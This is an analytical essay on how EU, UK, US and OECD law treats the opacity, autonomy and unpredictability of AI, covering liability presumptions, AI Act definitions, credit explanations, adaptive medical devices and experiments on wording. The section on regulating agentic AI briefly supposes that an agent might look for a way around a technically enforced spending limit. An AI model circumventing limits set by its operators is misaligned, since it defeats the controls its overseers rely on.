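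The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a proposal to help people sue over damage involving AI, lists only complexity, autonomy and opacity, leaving out unpredictability. Its scope again varies, from "the specific characteristics of AI" in the introduction to those of "certain AI systems" in the third recital. The strength of the claim varies too. These characteristics may make it "difficult or prohibitively expensive" to prove a case according to the introduction, and "excessively difficult, if not impossible" according to the recital.

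Someone who sues over another person's carelessness normally has to prove the carelessness, the damage and the causal link between them. When an AI system is involved, that link has two parts, from the carelessness to the system's output and from the output to the damage. The proposal would have made the first part easier to prove.

1. The claimant proves that the defendant broke a duty meant to prevent this kind of damage, for example by ignoring safety instructions.
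2. The circumstances make it likely that this influenced the system's output.
3. The claimant proves that the output caused the damage.
4. The court then presumes that the breach led to the output, unless the defendant shows otherwise.

In cases about high-risk systems, a defendant could have avoided the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. The Commission hoped this would encourage companies to document their systems and disclose what they knew. So although the Commission described opacity as a characteristic of AI, it expected companies to be able to reduce it.

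The proposal left out cases where an AI system only gives advice and a person acts on it. The Commission reasoned that a claimant can then trace the damage to a human act, so the AI doesn't make the case harder to prove. This is close to Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. But the Commission seems too optimistic about advice that people can't judge. A patient may easily prove that a doctor prescribed the wrong drug on a program's recommendation, but struggle to prove that the doctor was careless to trust the program.

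The proposal never became law. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw it, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that a notice on 6 October 2025 made the withdrawal official. The European Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*, mentions a study that instead recommended a law on liability for software in general, to make the rules clearer and avoid splitting the market. Such a law would also have covered ordinary programs, which can be too long for a claimant to follow.

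### Autonomy as "a design variable"

Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), from the Commission's own research service, point out in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* that two of the listed properties, complexity and autonomy, are not unique to AI. The level of autonomy depends on what a system can do, they write, but it "is still a design variable". But they treat opacity and unpredictability as intrinsic features of certain AI systems.

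Their view of autonomy fits the evidence that owners often give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. Their case for intrinsic opacity is weaker. They mention a "well-known trade-off between accuracy and interpretability", and in the next sentence cite Rudin on the limits of post-hoc explanation. But Rudin calls that trade-off a myth, at least for tabular data.

One of their imagined accidents, in which a delivery drone hits a child while landing, also suggests that opacity depends partly on design. If the drone's vision software keeps a list of the obstacles it has detected, an expert can check whether the child was on it. If a single network turns the camera images directly into rotor commands, there may be no such list, and the accident would be much harder to investigate. Both drones could use neural networks, so the difference would come from the manufacturer's choice of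 design, which it might make for good reasons, such as better flying.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues use "unpredictability" to mean surprising errors on unfamiliar inputs, not random output. These errors occur when the training data don't cover some situations or when a model fits its training examples too closely. A system can make them even if it never changes and always gives the same answer to the same input. The researchers add that some models keep an internal state, so the same input can lead to different outputs at different times, but this doesn't involve chance either.

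Fernández Llorca and colleagues also discuss continuous learning, in which a system keeps training while people use it. Two identical robots could then behave differently after a year in different cities. They give this feature less weight because they expect safety rules to forbid it wherever it could change a certified system's behaviour for the worse. Vehicle regulators had already reached a preliminary consensus against it. A developer can comply with such a ban by switching off the learning, but the product then no longer adapts.

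### A presumption for claimants who can't explain the machine

The European Union did pass the revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless, and it counts software as a product. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires.

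The new rules cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and member states have until that day to put them into national law. The original wording said "after 9 December". Since the old directive covers only products sold before that date, neither would have covered a product first sold on the day itself. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

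A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that the point is likely to be true but still faces excessive difficulties in proving it after the parties have disclosed their evidence, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The defendant may rebut the presumption.

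Fernández Llorca and colleagues imagine another accident, in which a street-cleaning robot collides with a colourful pram parked in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern. The collision damages the pram and slightly hurts the baby. Suppose the robot was first sold in 2027 and the parents sue its manufacturer.

1. The parents present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, such as a shop's video of the collision. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose the robot's logs and technical documents. If the manufacturer refused, the court would presume that the robot was defective.
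2. The manufacturer complies. An expert finds that the pram is missing from the robot's list of detected objects, but she can't tell why. A recent update had made the robot ignore uncertain detections, because it kept mistaking other things for obstacles and leaving areas uncleaned. But somebody could also have tampered with the banner to confuse the robot.
3. The parents argue that they face excessive difficulties. They don't have to prove this, or explain how the network works.
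4. They still have to show that a defect is likely. Suppose the expert parks prams in front of similar banners and the robot fails to detect 9 out of 20.
5. If this persuades the court, it presumes that the robot was defective. The manufacturer can still win if it proves, for instance, that the pram had no brake on and rolled into the robot too suddenly for any robot to stop.

The parents may win without learning why the robot failed to detect the pram. The directive moves part of the burden of this opacity from the people the robot injures to its manufacturer, though it doesn't make the robot less opaque. This shift gives manufacturers a reason to keep better logs or build systems that are easier to understand, since a company that can show exactly what its robot did has a better chance of rebutting the presumption.

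The presumption also does not depend on any claim about the nature of AI. In the recitals, the European Union (2024) gives machine learning as one example of complexity, alongside innovative medical devices and the link between a medicine and an illness. Courts decide case by case whether the claimant faces excessive difficulties. A parent who is an expert in robot vision might face fewer than most people. The rule therefore treats opacity as relative to a person, which fits the evidence better than the Commission's references to the opaqueness of AI.

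The treatment of unexpected behaviour has also changed. In 2020 the Commission wrote that when a system learns a bias during use that nobody could have anticipated at the design stage, the risk doesn't stem from a flaw in the original design. According to the directive's recitals, a company that designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for any resulting harm. On this view, building a product that can behave unexpectedly is a design choice, even though the particular behaviour may not be. If continuous learning changes a product substantially, the law treats it as a new product from the moment of the change, and the ten-year limit on claims starts again.

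Manufacturers do have one defence based on impossibility. They aren't liable if they prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the manufacturer knew. People can discover a fault without being able to explain it, so the maker of an opaque network can't rely on this defence just by arguing that nobody could have found the fault among millions of weights. In the example, an afternoon of tests with a few prams and a banner would have revealed the fault. Member states may also keep or introduce rules that deny this defence, although new ones may cover only specific categories of products.

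### Which systems the definitions cover

The Product Liability Directive doesn't need to define AI because it covers all software. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, so it has to define them. The definition, in Article 3(1), has seven elements. An AI system is machine-based, is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after release, has explicit or implicit objectives, and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings.

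The definition does not list opacity or randomness. A small decision tree trained on loan records has neither property but seems to meet the definition. A developer who made a chatbot's output perfectly repeatable, or even its workings perfectly readable, would still have to obey the Act.

This definition requires only a low minimum of autonomy, and the European Commission's guidelines treat anything above it as adjustable. They advise providers to consider a system's level of autonomy when planning how people will oversee it. The guidelines come closest to discussing varying output when they describe adaptiveness, which means that a system that has learned something new may respond differently to the same input. But adaptiveness is optional, and this variation comes from learning rather than sampling.

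The guidelines exclude some very simple predictors, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's. They also exclude systems that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could mean only that software for solving such problems faster isn't AI, or it could mean that a logistic regression model isn't AI either. On the second reading, a bank could escape the Act's rules by using one of the more readable kinds of credit model. The Commission adds that many years of established use can be a sign that a system does only basic data processing, which makes a method's age relevant as well as how it works.

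The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its current definition in November 2023, and the EU's wording follows it closely. The main difference is that the OECD says in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness, whereas the EU makes some autonomy a condition of being AI.

The UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) was a policy paper rather than a statute, and the government that published it left office in 2024. It relied on two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, instead of a fixed definition. Adaptive systems are trained "once or continually" and infer patterns that "often are not easily discernible to humans", as quoted in *AI regulation in the UK*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. Autonomous systems can make decisions without a person's express intent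 or ongoing control, according to Inside Global Tech's *UK Government Adopts a Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation* (2023).

The British term "adaptivity" and the European term "adaptiveness" mean different things. A model that developers train once and then freeze is adaptive in the British sense but not in the European one. The two British characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, can also occur separately, so a share-trading program made entirely of handwritten rules might qualify as AI through autonomy alone. The European AI Act, by contrast, is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written by people.

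| | EU AI Act | OECD | UK white paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Some is required | Varies between systems | One of two characteristics |
| Learning after release | Optional | Varies between systems | Not needed if the system was trained once |
| Opacity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Partly, through patterns that are "often" hard to discern |
| Randomness | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

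Only the British wording mentions opacity, because the government chose characteristics that it thought created a need for regulation. *The "Unicorn Kingdom's" AI White Paper*, by RPC, another law firm, summarises the government's reasoning that adaptivity and autonomy together make a system's outputs hard to explain, predict or control. An easily readable model, like the three-rule list for predicting re-arrest, is an awkward case because it was learned from data, but anyone can discern its patterns. The word "often" in the British wording keeps it from being a counterexample, but leaves unclear whether the framework was meant to cover it.

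A commentator in the Law Gazette called the two attributes in the UK framework "an inevitable consequence of the way that machine-learning systems are designed". This could mean that no machine learning system can avoid them, or that they follow from present designs and a developer might avoid them with a different one. The framework works equally well under either reading, since a regulator can deal with systems that are hard to explain without knowing whether the difficulty is avoidable.

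### Refused credit and the right to an explanation

The Product Liability Directive wouldn't help someone denied a loan by a bank's model. It covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of private data, but not a refusal by itself. The AI Act, however, treats credit assessment as high-risk, so providers will have to make these systems transparent enough for the companies using them to interpret the output, and people must be able to oversee them.

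These duties remain in the law but don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July. The regulation moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses including credit assessment, employment and education, which National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists among the postponed areas. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028.

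European data protection law already entitles an applicant refused by an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what that phrase means. A woman had been refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment had found that her credit was not good enough.

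The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her personal data it used and how. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that the company could tell her how different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the authority or court handling the case, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

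The ruling doesn't require a readable model. A lender could read the effect of a smaller debt from the curves of an additive credit model, or change the debt figure in a black box and run it again, provided the black box's output doesn't vary by chance. The second run would show the applicant what would have changed the result, but not how the network combined her data. This might not satisfy the ruling, because one changed answer doesn't describe the procedure the company applied.

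American lenders have had a related duty for decades. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. Saying that her score was too low isn't enough. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees this law, told lenders that they couldn't excuse a failure to give reasons by saying that their algorithm was too complex or opaque to understand. The agency can withdraw that guidance, but the duty would remain because it comes from the statute and the regulation.

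The reasons also have to describe the factors the lender actually considered. Post-hoc explanations may not meet this requirement because they can miss part of what the model does, as they did in Selbæk and Hammer's tests. A lender could use a black box and hope that the explanations are accurate enough, or it could use a model whose reasons it can read. If it can do neither, the law doesn't exempt it, and it has to make the decision some other way.

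### Models that change after approval

An AI medical device could change after regulators approve it. In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use, while an adaptive one changes as it learns. The AI devices the agency had cleared until then were typically locked, so manufacturers could evidently sell useful AI that didn't keep learning in use.

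To count as "locked", a system must give the same result for the same input and must not change with use. A language model with fixed weights meets the second condition because it doesn't learn from its users, but it fails the first if it samples its answers at random. With a fixed seed and deterministic inference, it would meet both. The definition made good sense for software that reads scans, which usually gives one answer per image, but it fits a chatbot less well.

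Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can send the FDA a plan that describes future changes to a device and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again.

The AI Act contains a similar idea. Working from the 2021 draft, Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that a high-risk system that changes substantially needs a new assessment, so continuous learning is practical only if the provider can determine the changes in advance. They think this may be virtually impossible in some settings. For instance, a robot that adjusts to the habits of each child it teaches may change in ways the provider could not list beforehand. The provider would then have to limit the learning or keep paying for new assessments.

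### Limits on autonomous weapons

Lawmakers find it hardest to agree on limits that rivals might gain from ignoring. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an international instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Many states want a binding treaty, but the United States has generally preferred non-binding measures.

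Weapons that use AI don't have to be autonomous. Engineers can build a drone that finds a target and then waits for a person to approve the strike. The dispute is about whether to require that approval, which takes time and needs a radio link that an enemy can jam. A state that keeps the person involved may be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, so any rule will depend on states accepting that disadvantage or trusting that their rivals have accepted it too.

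## How claims about AI's nature are used in policy arguments

Lawmakers can make a manufacturer pay for damage without deciding whether AI is opaque or autonomous by nature. People who argue for new rules often start by claiming that it is, and some of their proposals depend on that claim more than others.

### Unpredictability and limits on combined abilities

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should stop developers from building AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence.

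1. General-purpose AI is unpredictable. A chess program may surprise people with its moves, but it only plays chess. A general model can also surprise its developers with the kinds of things it can do.
2. This is most dangerous in a system that is also very capable and acts on its own.
3. Developers can build very useful AI that lacks at least one of the three properties.
4. Therefore, the law should make the combination of all three very expensive, or forbid it.

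Under Aguirre's proposal, developers of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody was careless. Systems that are weak, narrow or passive could qualify for ordinary fault-based rules. Aguirre also wants hard caps on computing, starting at 10^27 arithmetic operations in total for any model and 10^20 per second for running it.

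Aguirre calls the unpredictability of general AI "quite fundamental", and a footnote gives three reasons: nobody can say in general what a program will do without running it, outputs contain randomness, and training can produce abilities that nobody expected. The first reason applies to all software, including the chess program. Developers can deal with the second by fixing the seed and using deterministic inference. Aguirre considers the third particularly important for safety, but it is an observation about present training methods, not a theorem. He accepts that people could in principle build AI with guaranteed limits on its behaviour. His claim therefore covers only general AI built by present methods.

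If removing unpredictability is expensive but possible, the liability rule still works. A developer who pays for a more controllable system can present the evidence and escape strict liability, so the rule gives developers a reason to spend the money. A permanent ban would be harder to defend, because it would also cover any predictable system that someone managed to build. But Aguirre leaves open whether people should build such systems later, and argues that we would lose much less by waiting than by rushing. That argument needs only the weaker premise that nobody can build them safely yet.

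The claim that autonomy is separable is a bigger problem for the proposal. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to create a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. A company could release a passive model under the lighter rules, and a customer could then make it autonomous by running it in a loop with tools. The lighter rules would therefore have to account for who can change the set-up, as well as how the model behaves on release.

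The caps may also weaken with time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed to recognise images at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general models improved at the same rate, after five years a cap of 10^27 operations would allow roughly the performance that takes 10^29 today. He accepts that governments might have to lower the caps or replace them.

### Opacity as a reason to audit

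In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) draws conclusions about world politics from a claim about neural networks. Tran calls their opacity "structural and enduring" and says that even someone with all the weights may be unable to trace the causes of an output. Tran concludes that regulators who demand explanations from every system will meet resistance and should rely more on audits, certificates and records of design decisions. Tran argues that this would give countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India a chance to gain influence, because they could help certify AI systems that the United States and China can't check for each other.

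Tran compares this approach to drug regulation. Regulators have approved medicines without fully understanding how they work, relying on clinical trials, staged approval, monitoring after sale and compensation for people harmed. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because an applicant refused credit by a model still couldn't learn the reason from an audit of the model's error rate.

Some of Tran's evidence doesn't support the claim that opacity is structural. Tran says that predictions can't be reproduced because models sample their outputs, but random sampling can be repeated exactly. Tran also mentions image models that mistook huskies for wolves when there was snow in the background. This shows that a network can rely on something no person would, but also that people can sometimes find out what it relied on.

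Tran then gives economic reasons for opacity. Investors reward speed, companies want to keep their methods from rivals, and governments increasingly treat disclosure as a security risk. Under these pressures, opacity has turned from a "contingent design feature" into an accepted norm. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement that opacity is intrinsic to the mathematics, unless the two statements are about different systems, perhaps very large networks in one case and AI products in general in the other.

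If opacity is difficult but possible to remove, audits are still useful, because a readable model can also have a high error rate. But regulators would no longer have a reason to stop asking for explanations, especially in lending, where readable models are often nearly as accurate as black boxes. Certifiers could ask whether a more readable model would have been good enough. Countries in the middle would probably still have an opportunity too, because much of what Washington and Beijing can't check about each other's AI is secret, and inspectors who are locked out of a foreign data centre can't check even a readable model.

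### Opacity as a reason to rely on the user

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) is mainly about armed forces. It describes language models as opaque both in practice, because they are too large to inspect, and in principle, because perhaps no human can understand them.

1. People can't foresee all the mistakes of an opaque system, so they can't write rules that prevent them all.
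2. The default should therefore be not to use it.
3. Sometimes a person faces more decisions than she can make well, and neither her colleagues nor a better-understood system can take enough of them. She may then hand some to an opaque system.
4. No rulebook can tell her when she has reached that point, because it depends on an honest assessment of herself.
5. Armed forces should therefore develop judgement and character in the people who use these systems, alongside technical and institutional safeguards.

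For example, a commander who expects attacks on several fronts might let a system launch interceptors at incoming missiles and make the other decisions herself.

"In principle" has a looser meaning here than usual. One reason Wood and Rebera give is that people may not yet know the mathematics or natural laws behind a system, but a discovery could change that. Another is that training sets part of the program without human oversight, but people can still find meanings that nobody assigned, as ARC's researchers did for some units of their small network.

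If opacity is difficult but possible to remove, the commander's options are not limited to using the system or doing without it. Her army could have ordered a clearer one, for instance by requiring a target-recognition system to show which objects it had detected and where. Relying on her judgement leaves her to handle, while tired and in the middle of a battle, a problem that the manufacturer could have reduced years earlier.

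Wood and Rebera tell commanders to try deterministic systems first, which helps with random variation but not with opacity. They also say that someone who has delegated decisions should end the day with almost no capacity for judgement left, and that otherwise she delegated too much. A commander who followed this advice would be too depleted to handle a surprise attack that night.

### Autonomy as something to design

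*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) treats an agent's scope as something people can set. Its model is European data protection law, which requires companies to build privacy into a system from the start. On this view, a company that runs an agent must restrict it by technical means, rather than just promise to review its decisions, so that the agent can't make decisions beyond what the company expects. For example, a shop that lets an agent give refunds of up to £50 would need a payment tool that rejects anything higher.

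*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes design rules for the screens through which people supervise agents. It recommends starting with the features that companies have least reason to add voluntarily. Many developers already show an agent's reasoning, which makes the product easier to use, but few show the condition of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent runs. Government institutes and outside evaluators would test whether the required features work. A sandbox display might have exposed the open internet connection in the 2026 security exercises if it had tested the connection instead of just repeating the configuration file.

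Limits on autonomy can have drawbacks too, such as CaMeL's lower success rate, so a regulator might require them only for agents that could do serious damage.

A harder problem is that some design rules call for designs that don't exist. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes ways to correct the undesired behaviour of autonomous systems as "still a research topic". The shop can install a £50 limit now, but nobody can currently guarantee that the agent won't look for a way around it.

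### Excuses, unnecessary bans and impossible rules

Suppose a city council is considering software to help decide housing benefit claims, and a supplier says that AI is a black box by nature. Councillors who believe this see two options: accept refusals that nobody can explain, which excuses the supplier from trying to do better, or ban AI from benefit decisions. They may overlook an additive model whose sums a claimant can check, or a system that drafts decisions for an official to approve. A ban might still be right for another reason, such as council records that are full of errors.

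The opposite mistake is to treat a hard limit as a supplier's choice. The council might demand a tool that can check any program for data leaks and never be wrong. Rice's theorem shows that no such tool can exist, however much the supplier spends. The council could instead require software restricted enough that someone can prove it doesn't leak data.

Many demands fall between these cases. For example, researchers can't supply a complete and readable account of a language model's answer, though nobody has proved that it's impossible. A law that required such accounts would in effect ban language models from the uses it covered until researchers succeeded. Lawmakers may want that, and a temporary ban can be sensible where mistakes do serious harm. If they don't realise they are imposing a ban, suppliers will probably respond with explanations that sound right but may be inaccurate. Tran warns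 that post-hoc explanations can make an opaque system look accountable while hiding its biases.

The council could avoid both mistakes by going slightly further than Rudin's proposed ban and requiring a readable system unless the supplier shows that none does the job nearly as well. This rule would automatically become stricter as readable systems improved, and no one would have to decide whether opacity is essential. Its weakness is that the supplier knows more than the council about the alternatives and has an incentive to dispute what "nearly as well" means.

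### Experiments on wording

People may react to a word such as "AI" or "agent" before they hear any argument about what the system must be like. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer and colleagues (2021) showed each of 397 people, most of them British, one of ten terms for a decision-making system, with no other information about it. The choice of term explained 14% of the variation in how controllable people thought the system was and 11% of the variation in how complex they thought it was. People rated "artificial intelligence" as less controllable than "computer program", "computer" or "robot". But the term made no significant difference to how well they expected the system to perform 13 tasks compared with a human.

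In a second experiment, 622 people read about a decision that a manager or an automated system had made at work. When the system judged employees from recordings of their calls, its average fairness rating ranged from 3.00 to 4.05 on a seven-point scale, depending on what the text called it. When it assigned maintenance work, the range was only 5.56 to 5.91. The wording made more difference for the more controversial use, although the task affected ratings more than the wording did. Across both tasks, people rated an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" as fairer than "artificial intelligence". A company that wants to avoid a dispute therefore has some reason to prefer those terms, but Langer and colleagues didn't measure whether the wording changed which rules people supported.

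Describing an AI as an agent can lead people to assign more responsibility to its developer as well as to the AI, although such language might be expected to let developers blame the machine. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a story based on a portrait made with AI that sold at Christie's for $432,500. About 320 people read either that an artist had used the AI as a tool or that the AI was itself an artist. Those who read the second version assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. The test statistics imply small to moderate differences of about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations.

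Describing the AI as an agent moved blame away from the person using the system and partly towards its developer. In both stories, people still held the artist most responsible. The AI took independent actions in only one of the stories, so the result isn't purely an effect of wording. The result for paintings may also not apply to refused loans.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) is more closely related to policy. It reports experiments in which American adults read about an imaginary assistant called Corion. In one experiment, 254 people read either that Corion could switch itself on and change its own goals, or that it could do neither. In another, 256 people read that it did or didn't have feelings and senses. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each description changed people's answers about AI in general.

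| | Autonomous | Sentient |
|---|---|---|
| AI may harm people | +0.28 | +0.32 |
| Support for banning advanced AI | +0.12 (not significant) | +0.30 |

Reading about an autonomous AI made people somewhat more worried but didn't clearly increase their support for bans. The margin of error ran from a fall of about a quarter of a point to a rise of 0.7 on a seven-point scale, so a modest effect remains possible. People might also have answered differently if the researchers had asked about requiring a person's approval before an AI acts, rather than about bans on things such as AI-enhanced humans.

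The content of a text may matter more than its style. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 Americans read seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or plain wording. When results for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the wordings on 12 of 13 measures, including views on who is responsible for harm and whether humans may lose control of AI. The evidence on the thirteenth measure was inconclusive.

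Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, and afterwards they had less confidence in safety testing and a worse opinion of AI's effect on society. The data on safety testing were about 37 times as likely if people's views had changed as if they hadn't. The articles had no clear effect on whether people expected humans to lose control of AI.

This experiment didn't test the effect of the black-box claim, because both versions of the text about language models said that nobody fully understands them. One version referred to how the models "think" and the other to the mechanisms behind them. Hou and colleagues also measured opinions right after a single reading, so they can't rule out an effect from hearing the same phrases for years.

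None of these studies tested policymakers or compared calling a property inherent with calling it a design choice. Researchers could test this directly by giving legislative staff two versions of the same report about a wrongly refused loan. The stated cause would be the inherent opacity of AI in one version and the bank's decision to buy an opaque model in the other. The staff would then choose between a ban, a duty to explain and no new rule.
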